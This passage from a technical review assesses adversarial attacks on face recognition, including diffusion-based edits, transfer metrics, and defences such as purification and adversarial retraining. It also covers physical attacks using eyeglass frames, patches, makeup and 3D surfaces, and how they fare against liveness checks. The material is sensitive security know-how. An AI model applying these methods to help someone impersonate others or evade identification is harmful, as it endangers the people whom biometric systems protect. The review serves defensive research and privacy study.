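Synthesis attacks have the four highest averages and pixel-noise attacks the two lowest, but the families overlap. P3-Mask, which only adds noise, beats both CLIP2Protect and Adv-Diffusion, and on FaceNet even TIP-IM beats those two. Visibility alone does not seem to explain why some edits transfer better, because Adv-Diffusion lost half of its success on FaceNet while TIP-IM lost almost none.

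The P3-Mask figure calls for caution because the method was designed for evasion, whereas this table is supposed to measure impersonation of a chosen target, and Ahmadieh and Karimian don't explain how they adapted it. The methods may also have used different surrogates and budgets, and all the rates include pairs that already matched before the attack.

The paper's summary makes DiffAttack's lead look larger than it is. It reports a lead of 15.28 points over noise-based methods, which is the gap to P3-Mask, and 5.21 points over semantic methods, which is the gap to Adv-CPG. However, DiffAIM, which the paper classes with the makeup attacks, is only 2.01 points behind.

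DiffAttack also doesn't lead on FaceNet, where DiffAIM and Adv-CPG beat it on both datasets and DiffAM beats it on FFHQ. This matters because FaceNet may be the only recogniser in the table that DiffAttack did not use as a surrogate. In the paper's threat model, the attack on each recogniser uses the other three as surrogates. However, the introduction and loss definition give a fixed set of surrogates (IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace), and the list of contributions mentions black-box success only against FaceNet.

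If the surrogate models were rotated, every column measures transfer. If they were fixed, six of the eight success rates come from recognisers whose gradients the attack used, so the average of 84.86% is mostly a white-box result. DiffAttack's 30-point drop on FaceNet is consistent with fixed surrogates but doesn't prove they were used, because FaceNet was also the hardest recogniser to fool for nearly every other method. FaceNet's 62.63% is the safer measure of DiffAttack's transferability because it is the only result that is black-box in both cases.

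### Two synthesis attacks with different transfer

Shapira and colleagues compare transfer for two synthesis attacks, BoundStyle and DiffPrivate, on the same seven recognisers. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of pairs on which an evasion attack made on recogniser $i$ succeeds against recogniser $j$. The transfer score $T$ divides each black-box success rate by the white-box rate of the same attack, then averages these fractions over all combinations of two different recognisers. For $N$ recognisers, it is

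$$T = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ii}}$$

An attack that fools its own recogniser on 60% of pairs and the others on 45% would score 0.75. A score of 1 means that the attack fools the other recognisers as often as its own.

Shapira and colleagues computed $T$ at the largest budgets they tested. In the table, white-box success is the average over the seven recognisers. The last column is that average multiplied by $T$. It is only a rough estimate because $T$ is an average of ratios.

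| Attack | Dataset | White-box success | $T$ | Estimated success on other recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | LFW | 54% | 0.76 | 41% |
| BoundStyle | VGG-Face | 63% | 0.86 | 54% |
| DiffPrivate | LFW | 65% | 0.43 | 28% |
| DiffPrivate | VGG-Face | 84% | 0.68 | 57% |

BoundStyle retains a larger share of its success than DiffPrivate on both datasets, but this doesn't always give it a higher success rate on unseen recognisers. On VGG-Face, DiffPrivate's initial success rate is so much higher that the two attacks end up about equal. Someone choosing a privacy tool therefore needs the black-box success rate as well as $T$.

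DiffPrivate's attacks transferred worst between different types of network. On LFW, the transformer SwinT accepted 49% of the pairs when DiffPrivate had attacked it directly, but 90% to 97% when the images came from attacks on convolutional networks. BoundStyle's results varied much less with the choice of surrogate.

$T$ can also be high because the edited face no longer looks like the same person. Replacing Anna's photograph with a stranger's would give a $T$ close to 1, because every accurate recogniser would reject the pair. At the budget used for $T$, people accepted only a third of BoundStyle's same-person pairs, compared with 47% of DiffPrivate's, so some of BoundStyle's apparent transfer may come from this loss of likeness. Poor reconstructions would also raise $T$, since they lower the similarity on every recogniser. That might explain part of DiffPrivate's higher score on VGG-Face,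 where even its smallest edit caused many rejections.

Part of the gap comes from DiffPrivate's stopping rule. In the main tests, it stopped searching as soon as it fooled the white-box recogniser, which leaves little margin for a recogniser that responds less strongly. Without this rule, $T$ on LFW was 0.53 after 20 steps and 0.61 after 70. Shapira and colleagues warn that these scores aren't directly comparable with the main ones, and use them to argue that a shorter search wouldn't have transferred better. But the scores also suggest that the stopping rule accounts for a good part of the difference between 0.43 and 0.76. A gap of about 0.15 remains even after 70 steps.

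### Transfer depends on whose face it is

Both datasets are mostly photographs of public figures. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that both generated faces and pixel noise can transfer far less well on a more varied set of faces.

Kim and colleagues' method generates a face that looks different from the target but that a face recognition system matches to them. They propose that the embeddings of faces with a given attribute, such as those labelled female, include a smaller sphere, called an attributed subsphere, within the sphere of all unit-length embeddings. The method projects the target's embedding onto that subsphere to get a nearby embedding with the chosen attribute, then uses a reconstruction network to turn it into a face, with no step-by-step search.

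The method works because a projection keeps a surprising amount of the original direction. If the full space has $d$ dimensions and the subsphere spans $k$ of them, the angle $\theta$ between a random embedding and its projection satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{k}{d}$$

With $d = 512$ and $k = 128$, a typical cosine similarity is about 0.5, well above 0.34, which Kim and colleagues give as the upper end of usual thresholds. A recogniser could therefore accept many faces that look nothing like the target. Raising the threshold $\tau$ makes such matches harder to produce, because the subsphere then needs at least about $d\tau^2$ dimensions, but it also rejects more genuine users.

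This calculation applies to one recogniser's embedding space, and the generated faces transferred only partly to another. Attacks on some targets failed consistently. The similarities were also much lower for targets from FairFace, a demographically balanced collection, than for targets from LFW.

Kim and colleagues checked whether their method was at fault by running an evasion test with PGD, which adds ordinary pixel noise. The budget limits the length of the whole change.

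| Budget | Recogniser tested | LFW | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | The one attacked | 26.4% | 89.9% |
| 0.25 | Another one | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | The one attacked | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | Another one | 87.6% | 5.3% |

At the larger budget, the attack had the same white-box success rate on LFW and FairFace, but it transferred well on LFW and almost never on FairFace. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training data. More than three-quarters of the faces in LFW and in a widely used training set are white, compared with less than a quarter in FairFace. Two recognisers trained on few examples of some groups may arrange those faces differently, so a change that works on one is unlikely to work on the other.

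The explanation is plausible, but LFW and FairFace also differ in how their photographs were collected, so comparing demographic groups within one dataset would be more convincing. Still, average transfer rates can mislead. An attack with a high transfer rate on celebrity portraits may fail on other people, and a privacy tool might protect some users far less than others. Ahmadieh and Karimian criticise earlier attacks for failing when the source and target belong to different demographic groups, but they report no results by group for DiffAttack.

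### Hidden noise in DiffPrivate's edits

BoundStyle and DiffPrivate both make visible edits, so visibility alone can't explain why they transfer differently. Shapira and colleagues argue that DiffPrivate also relies on fine noise that people can't see, and cite three kinds of evidence besides its poor transfer.

The first is the frequency of the changes. Shapira and colleagues subtracted the original image from the attacked one and applied a Fourier transform, which splits the difference into patterns of increasing fineness. For BoundStyle, more than 90% of the energy lay within a radius of about 15, or patterns that repeat at most about 15 times across the image. For DiffPrivate, the same share lay within a radius of about 30. In a crop 112 pixels wide, patterns at those limits would repeat about every seven and every four pixels, respectively.

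This measurement shows that DiffPrivate makes finer changes, but not that they cause the rejections. Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder lose some fine detail even without an attack, and that loss would appear in the difference too. Energy also doesn't reliably indicate importance, because a faint pattern can still move an embedding a long way.

Filtering is a better test because it shows whether an attack still works once the fine detail is gone. Shapira and colleagues made the attacks on undefended recognisers and then applied JPEG compression, blurring, denoising and similar filters. The best filter raised robust accuracy by at most 6.0 points against BoundStyle, compared with 31.5 points against DiffPrivate in the main results. With the recogniser RepVGG on LFW, robust accuracy was 38.0% under DiffPrivate's largest edits and rose to 69.9% after feature squeezing, which reduces the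 number of colour levels. Roughly half of DiffPrivate's successes disappeared, so the rest must have had a cause other than fine detail, such as the visible edits or damage from the filter itself.

The third piece of evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues, who retrained ResNet with and without examples of pixel noise. Including the noise raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points but changed it against BoundStyle by about one point in either direction. This agrees with the filter test, and together the two results are good evidence that DiffPrivate combines a visible edit with a hidden perturbation.

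Some pixel noise may survive compression, even though a filter succeeded against one noisy attack. Lyu and colleagues compressed their attacked images to JPEG quality 50, resized them by up to 20% and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, and reported only minor losses. Their smoothing step may explain some of this durability. One result looks doubtful because the figures for their attack on MegaGAN are identical before and after compression on all five measures. They may have copied that row by mistake.

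In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the attacker also didn't know that a filter would be applied. An attacker who expects compression or blurring can include it in the optimisation, as BoundStyle does with cropping and alignment. The gain of 31.5 points is therefore best read as protection against attackers who don't expect a filter.

### Purification with a diffusion model

DiffPure cleans an image by adding random noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. Moderate noise hides fine patterns before coarse ones, because most of the contrast in a photograph comes from its coarse structure. The diffusion model then replaces the attacker's pattern with ordinary-looking detail.

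The table compares it with the other defences that Shapira and colleagues tested. Each figure is the largest reported change in robust accuracy when the attacker knew the original recogniser but not the defence. StyleAT, their own defence, retrains the recogniser instead of cleaning the image.

| Defence | Against BoundStyle | Against DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, blurring and similar filters | +6.0 points | +31.5 points |
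| DiffPure | −6.0 points | +36.6 points |
| StyleAT | +33.3 points | +50.9 points |

DiffPure helped recognition more than any filter did against DiffPrivate's larger edits, but made it worse under BoundStyle. An older face with thinner hair is still an ordinary face, so the diffusion model is unlikely to undo the edit. Redrawing the fine detail may also remove some of what the recogniser could still use to identify the person.

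Shapira and colleagues propose instead that purification works when the attack's structure matches the way a latent diffusion model operates. Their results can't separate the two explanations, because DiffPrivate both uses a diffusion model and adds fine noise. Running DiffPure on ordinary PGD images would help distinguish them, since PGD adds noise without using a diffusion model.

The 2025 attack on diffusion purification, described earlier, optimises its edit to survive denoising, so a defender who tests DiffPure only against older attacks could overestimate the protection it gives.

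### FaceGuard and the limits of subtraction

*FaceGuard*, the 2020 system by Deb and colleagues, dates from an earlier period, when most attacks added a mask to the photograph. One network generates masks that fool a recogniser, a second learns to detect them, and a third learns to remove them. The generator receives random numbers along with each photograph, and a loss trains it to produce different masks from different numbers. This variety mattered because detectors trained on one attack often missed others. For example, one trained on FGSM images failed on PGD images.

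In use, the detector examines each photograph first. If it flags an attack, the third network, $P$, estimates the mask and subtracts it:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x' - P(x')$$

Across the six attacks tested, the detector missed 46 of 54,984 attacked images and wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real ones. Of the 46 misses, 44 came from an attack that warps the shape of the face instead of adding noise. Removing the attacks was harder than detecting them, and ArcFace still rejected more than a fifth of the attacked same-person pairs after removal.

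Deb and colleagues also found that faint masks were harder to detect but did less damage to recognition after removal, while heavy masks were easy to detect and hard to remove. Subtracting a mask can't restore details that a generative model has discarded. FaceGuard was tested on attacks that predate today's diffusion models, and the attackers didn't know about the defence, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it protects against current synthesis attacks.

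Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector can only establish that someone edited the photograph, and the recogniser must still identify the person in it. Rejecting every edited picture would also turn away people who had used a beauty filter. Shapira and colleagues add that detectors often generalise poorly to images from new generative models.

### Retraining the recogniser with StyleAT

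Adversarial training did badly in the FaceGuard comparison. The four versions that Deb and colleagues tested reduced the share of attacked pairs that ArcFace accepted from 34.27% to between 11% and 18%, and made it reject more unaltered pairs. StyleAT did better on both measures, but in a different test with different attacks.

For each training photograph $a$, StyleAT takes another photograph $p$ of the same person and the most similar photograph $n$ of somebody else in the batch. With sim as the cosine similarity between embeddings, it minimises a triplet loss:

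$$[\text{sim}(n,a) - \text{sim}(p,a) + \mu]_+$$

The loss is zero only when the same-person pair is more similar than the different-person pair by at least the margin $\mu$. StyleAT computes it for three versions of $a$: the unaltered photograph, a version edited by BoundStyle, and the edited version with PGD noise added. The first preserves ordinary accuracy, the second trains the recogniser to tolerate visible edits, and the third does the same for hidden noise like DiffPrivate's.

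StyleAT uses a faster version of BoundStyle that takes three steps instead of 30 but is still strong. On LFW at the largest budget, the faster version lowered ResNet's robust accuracy from 99.1% to 51.2%, while the full version lowered it to 39.5%.

The next table shows robust accuracy before and after StyleAT when the attacker has full access to the retrained recogniser.

| Recogniser and dataset | BoundStyle, budget 2 | BoundStyle, budget 3 | DiffPrivate, budget 4 | DiffPrivate, budget 6 |
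|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, LFW | 70.8% → 84.3% | 39.5% → 50.7% | 71.8% → 86.6% | 33.8% → 47.2% |
| RepVGG, LFW | 69.4% → 84.7% | 40.5% → 54.3% | 72.7% → 92.6% | 38.0% → 50.0% |
| ResNet, VGG-Face | 59.6% → 65.4% | 34.6% → 35.3% | 30.3% → 41.9% | 17.4% → 18.1% |
| RepVGG, VGG-Face | 60.3% → 69.9% | 32.0% → 35.7% | 32.3% → 43.2% | 17.4% → 20.6% |

The gains on LFW are substantial, including against DiffPrivate, which StyleAT never used in training. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 99.4% or higher. On VGG-Face, the gains nearly vanish at the largest budgets, and the confidence intervals overlap throughout, partly because the test had only 156 pairs.

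An older defence, DOA, trains the recogniser on faces with adversarial patches. On LFW, it protected ResNet against DiffPrivate at budget 5 about as well as StyleAT did (54.6% versus 54.2%). But against BoundStyle at its largest budget, it lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 6 points on both datasets, so resistance to local patches didn't carry over to edits of the whole face.

StyleAT looks much stronger when the attacker has only the recogniser from before retraining. At DiffPrivate's largest budget, RepVGG then accepted 88.9% of the LFW pairs, compared with 50.0% when the attacker had the retrained version (the white-box case). Most of the higher figure comes from the attacker using out-of-date weights, and DiffPrivate transfers poorly between recognisers anyway. An operator who publishes or leaks the retrained model should expect protection closer to the white-box result.

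Shapira and colleagues tested only evasion. StyleAT trains a recogniser to accept a person despite changes to features such as nose shape and face width, but those features also help tell people apart. The threshold was set on unaltered pairs, so the 1% false acceptance rate (FAR) doesn't cover faces edited to impersonate someone else. An operator worried about impostors would need to repeat the test with impersonation attacks, and at a stricter FAR, before relying on the defence.

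## Attacks that must pass through a camera

Most of the attacks described so far reach the recogniser as a file. Someone protecting their privacy edits a photograph before posting it, or, as in Huang's scenario, an employee uploads one to a staff database. The website may compress the file and the recogniser will crop it, but the attacker chooses every pixel of the file they submit. At a door or in the street, the system takes its own picture, so the attacker can change only the person or something the person wears or holds. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that image-editing tools offer no protection when a stranger takes the photograph.

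### What happens between the screen and the recogniser

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* describes how a physical attack loses information both when the digital pattern is printed and when a camera captures it. A printer can't reproduce every colour or the finest detail. The camera then samples the scene on its own pixel grid, at a distance, angle and brightness that the attacker doesn't control. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, add lens distortion, sensor noise, colour reconstruction, white balance and compression, which all occur inside the camera. They report that attacks designed without modelling these steps succeed much less often after realistic capture.

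Nobody can simply wear whole-face pixel noise, because small shifts and colour errors can disrupt it. If an aligned crop 112 pixels wide spans roughly 17 centimetres of a real head, each pixel covers about 1.5 millimetres. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, shifting the sampling positions by half a pixel greatly weakened MI-FGSM's noise. That is about 0.75 millimetres on skin, and a smile moves the cheek further. The noise is also faint, since a change of 8 grey levels is about 3% of the full range, and ordinary errors in colour reproduction can be larger.

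Even perfect printing wouldn't solve the problem, because the attack is fitted to one existing photograph, often including its background, while a worn pattern has to work in photographs that haven't been taken yet. Physical attacks therefore usually change a small area as strongly as necessary instead of keeping the changes faint. They are limited mainly by the area of the pattern rather than the size of each pixel change.

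### Optimising over many simulated conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard way to prepare for an unknown picture, called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many captures and optimises the average result. For evasion with a worn pattern $p$, the goal is

$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\cos\big(f(t(x_p)),\, f(y)\big)\big]$$

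Here $x_p$ is the face with the pattern on it, $y$ is the person's enrolled photograph and $f$ computes the embedding. Each $t$ is one random combination of conditions, such as rotation, distance, brightness and camera noise, drawn from a chosen range $T$. At every step, the search draws several combinations, computes the gradient through each and updates the pattern using their average. For impersonation, $y$ is a photograph of the target and the search maximises the similarity. Croft and colleagues apply the same principle without a camera when they average over crops.

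Athalye and colleagues attacked an object classifier, so their figures don't apply to faces. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 82 photographs of the turtle and 59 of the baseball. They also found that an attack generally requires a larger change to the object if it must work under a wider range of conditions. Fine detail that disappears under any one of those conditions is of little use, which helps explain why physical patterns tend to be coarse and conspicuous.

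The formula averages over the simulated conditions, so a pattern can score well while failing completely in some of them. If 80% of the simulated pictures are frontal, a pattern that always works from the front but never in profile scores 80%. Testers should therefore report results separately for each pose and lighting condition, and include some conditions that the simulation left out.

### Free pixels or a generator

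The choice between perturbation and synthesis returns inside the small area. With a mask $M$ that equals 1 in the area and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p$$

The attacker can choose every pixel of $p$ freely, or set $p = G(z)$ and search the latent code $z$, which limits the area to what the generator $G$ can produce. Of the 40 physical attacks in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, 29 search pixels and 11 search a latent space. Four of the five makeup attacks search a latent space, but none of the ten attacks that use light do, because a change to a latent code is hard to translate into a change of lighting.

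Eyeglass frames are the earliest example of both designs. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues optimised the colours of a frame that covered about 6.5% of the face image, according to Vakhshiteh and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the optimisation used a set of face images rather than a single image, and that evasion succeeded more than 80% of the time. Success at impersonation depended on the target.

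*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the recognisers in the physical trial were trained to identify only ten people, five from the researchers' laboratory and five celebrities. Choosing among ten known people is much simpler than comparing embeddings at a fixed false acceptance rate (FAR). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* reports that the 2016 frames also failed against later, stronger recognisers.

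*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) recounts that the same researchers came to regard their frames as conspicuous. For the next version, they trained a GAN on pictures of real eyeglass frames. The discriminator pushed the generator towards designs that could pass for ordinary frames, while an attack loss pushed it towards designs that fool the recogniser. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* adds that the new frames no longer depended on one attacker's face. The generator was meant to make the frames look more ordinary and easier to reuse. Both versions were white-box attacks, so they offer no evidence on whether a generator improves transfer.

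### What the restriction did for transfer

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of filling the same eyeglass-shaped area, using the same attack loss. One version optimised the pixels directly. The other, GenAP, optimised the latent code of a StyleGAN2 generator trained on faces, so the area filled with features such as eyebrows and eyelids.

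The table gives impersonation success on 400 CelebA-HQ pairs, with ArcFace as the surrogate. These are digital results, and each threshold maximizes accuracy on LFW rather than meeting a chosen FAR.

| Content of the area | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own features, pasted in | 47.3% | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| Free pixels, search starts from the source face | 100% | 36.8% | 27.3% |
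| Free pixels, search starts from the target's face | 100% | 49.8% | 34.3% |
| Generator trained on faces | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% |
| Generator trained on cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |

The face generator's patterns transferred best. Patterns made of car features fooled the surrogate almost every time but seldom fooled other recognisers, so a smaller search space is not enough by itself for transfer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that different recognisers respond to face-like features in related ways. GenAP also beat a simple paste of the target's features, so it did more than copy the target.

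Part of GenAP's advantage came from an easier search. Free pixels did much better when the search started from the target's face, which reduced GenAP's lead on CosFace from 21.5 points to 8.5. Free pixels also transferred worse when Xiao and colleagues let them change by more than about 40 grey levels, even though a larger budget includes every pattern that a smaller one allows. In both cases, the search missed better patterns that were available.

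The gain was larger for evasion. With ArcFace as the surrogate, success on CosFace rose from 29.8% with free pixels to 61.0% with the generator. The main exception was impersonation with FaceNet as the surrogate, where free pixels that started from the target's face succeeded more often than the generator on both ArcFace (30.0% against 27.5%) and CosFace (33.0% against 24.5%). Restricting the pattern also lowered success on FaceNet itself, from 97.8% to 90.3%.

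The physical evidence is limited. One volunteer wore eyeglasses for three targets, and Xiao and colleagues compared 100 video frames for each. On two unseen recognisers, the generator's eyeglasses gave a higher average similarity in five of six comparisons, but the highest average was only 0.334. They report similarities but no success rates, so the test doesn't show whether any video frame would have produced a false match.

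### Three recent trials with volunteers

More recent studies have tested more people, but none of the three below used a generative model to produce the pattern. They show how much of an attack's effect remains after a camera captures the pattern, but they can't establish whether a generative model helps.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a grey patch called GaP by adding soft blobs one at a time, keeping whichever lowered ArcFace's similarity score the most. The search used only scores, not gradients. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) presented DiPA, an attack that displays a patch on a phone screen. *Adversarial Camouflage* used painted stripes and chevrons described by a few numbers for width, angle and colours. All three attacks aim at evasion.

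| | GaP | DiPA | *Adversarial Camouflage* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | One for everybody | Several for each person | One for everybody |
| People | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Test | 60-second videos, indoors and outdoors | 125 attempts per method at one commercial camera | 1,120 photographs, five poses, two distances |
| Result | ArcFace misidentified 63–72% of frames, FaceNet 92–99% | Camera misidentified 56% with smoothing, 48% without | Average accuracy of ten recognisers fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
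| Comparison without the attack | None for the videos | Described, without figures | Unpainted faces and a random pattern |

GaP's high rates are hard to interpret without videos of the same people wearing no patch. The participants walked towards the camera, so the recognisers may have failed on some frames anyway. The digital tests on LFW did include controls. GaP stopped FaceNet from matching 86.4% of pairs, but a piece of another person's skin in the same area stopped 68.2%. Much of FaceNet's weakness therefore did not depend on the optimised pattern. The ArcFace results are better evidence that the pattern matters, since GaP stopped 80.7% of matches and the skin stopped 5.7%.

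Kaznacheev and colleagues also contradict themselves on the test conditions. They report results for recordings made in outdoor daylight, but write in their limitations section that the physical test took place indoors.

GaP offers some evidence that restricting the search can help even without a generator. When Kaznacheev and colleagues allowed colour, success fell from 80.7% to 70.1% on ArcFace and from 86.4% to 58.2% on FaceNet. Allowing asymmetrical patterns also lowered both figures. The freer searches could still have chosen a grey, symmetrical pattern, so these drops look like the same search failure that Xiao and colleagues found.

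DiPA did better than three earlier attacks shown on the same phone, which succeeded in 24% to 28% of attempts. The version with smoothing, a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, scored 8 points higher at the camera than the version without it and also produced lower similarities on the two other systems tested. These results don't support Leonenkova and colleagues' argument that a screen makes smoothing unnecessary because nobody has to print the pattern. With 125 attempts per version, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about ±12 points even if the attempts are treated as independent, which they aren't because the same five people made them.

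*Adversarial Camouflage* has the best controls. A random pattern lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points and the best optimised pattern by 19.3, so about 15 points came from the optimisation. With the best pattern, accuracy fell to 49% and 55% on two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on all three transformer models.

That study used a generative model differently, to predict the result of the physical test. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drew the patterns onto LFW photographs, and the same ten recognisers then scored the edited pictures.

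| Pattern | Accuracy on edited pictures | Accuracy on painted volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best optimised | 26.2% | 80.2% |
| Best stripes with restricted colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |

The simulation ranked the three patterns correctly but greatly exaggerated their effect. Part of the gap comes from differences other than the camera and the painting, since the two tests used different people and different kinds of photograph. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and each person's were all taken on a single day, which makes faces easier to match. The thresholds also came from the volunteers' own unpainted photographs. A stricter threshold would make evasion easier, and *Adversarial Camouflage* suggests that stricter thresholds are why several painted participants couldn't unlock their phones.

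### Worn makeup and three-dimensional faces

A makeup generator produces a picture of a face wearing makeup, and someone then has to copy that makeup onto skin. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* describes two studies in which makeup artists did this by hand. One used pixel gradients to find the features that mattered most to a surrogate model, and tested only evasion. The other used a GAN and blurred the edges of the makeup to blend it into the face. Copying by hand introduces errors that vary with the artist and that a simulation of printing or camera noise doesn't cover.

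The survey rates makeup as harder for people to notice than stickers or accessories, but more complex to apply and less stable across conditions. Wei and colleagues caution that claims of inconspicuousness, including those for makeup, are largely argued rather than measured. Makeup can also be hard to reuse. ImU, which searches StyleGAN's latent code, needs photographs of both people and a new optimisation for each user, according to *Adversarial Camouflage*.

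Flat patterns also change appearance when the head turns. AT3D, the 2023 attack based on a three-dimensional face model, avoids this. It searches over far fewer coefficients than there are points on the textured surface it produces. Wei and colleagues credit this smaller space with a faster search, fewer poor local solutions and better transfer, much as Xiao and colleagues did for their generator. The later attack Face3DAdv uses a generator of three-dimensional faces and simulates viewpoint and lighting as it searches.

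AT3D also shows that the two design categories are not sharply separated. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* lists AT3D among the pixel-space attacks, although the attack searches over coefficients that can only describe faces. How well an attack transfers seems to depend more on the kind of pattern its search can produce than on whether a neural network generates that pattern.

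### A fully generated face in front of a camera

A face generated from scratch exists only as an image, so an attacker has to print it, display it on a screen or turn it into a mask to show it to a camera. Projecting a pattern onto a real face, as some attacks do, comes closest to an alternative. But a projector can only add light to the skin and can't change the shape of the head, so the camera records a mixture of the pattern and the real face. Makeup has a similar limit. Neither survey describes a way to present a complete generated face without a print, screen or mask.

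Many systems defend against prints, screens and masks with a liveness check, an automated test of whether a real person is in front of the camera. The check may prompt the person to blink, smile or turn their head, or it may test for depth and skin texture. A printed face can't blink. A screen can show a moving face, but it is flat. A mask has depth but may not move or reflect light as skin does.

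A small patch leaves most of a living face visible, so a request to blink may not expose it. But Wei and colleagues say that anti-spoofing defences can detect flat accessories, and they present three-dimensional surfaces as a response. In physical tests, AT3D's surfaces evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. It is unclear how current checks would perform. Wei and colleagues note that the field still lacks standard benchmarks for liveness under varied lighting, so AT3D's result is hard to compare with those of other attacks.

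An impostor has to pass the liveness check and fool the recogniser in the same attempt. Suppose that an attack fools the recogniser in 60% of attempts and passes the liveness check in 30%. It could do both in anywhere from 0% to 30% of attempts, so the separate success rates don't show how often the whole system fails. Testers need to record both results for every attempt.

Evasion is different because an attacker who wants to avoid identification loses nothing if the system rejects their face as fake, unless the rejection alerts a guard. Checks that require people to blink on request also can't be used on passers-by in the street.

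Liveness checks do not protect against an attacked photograph that is already in the database, as in Huang's scenario. They also protect a system only if its images come from the camera. If software can replace the camera's signal with a generated video, the attacker again controls the pixels, and printing, lighting and pose no longer interfere with the attack.
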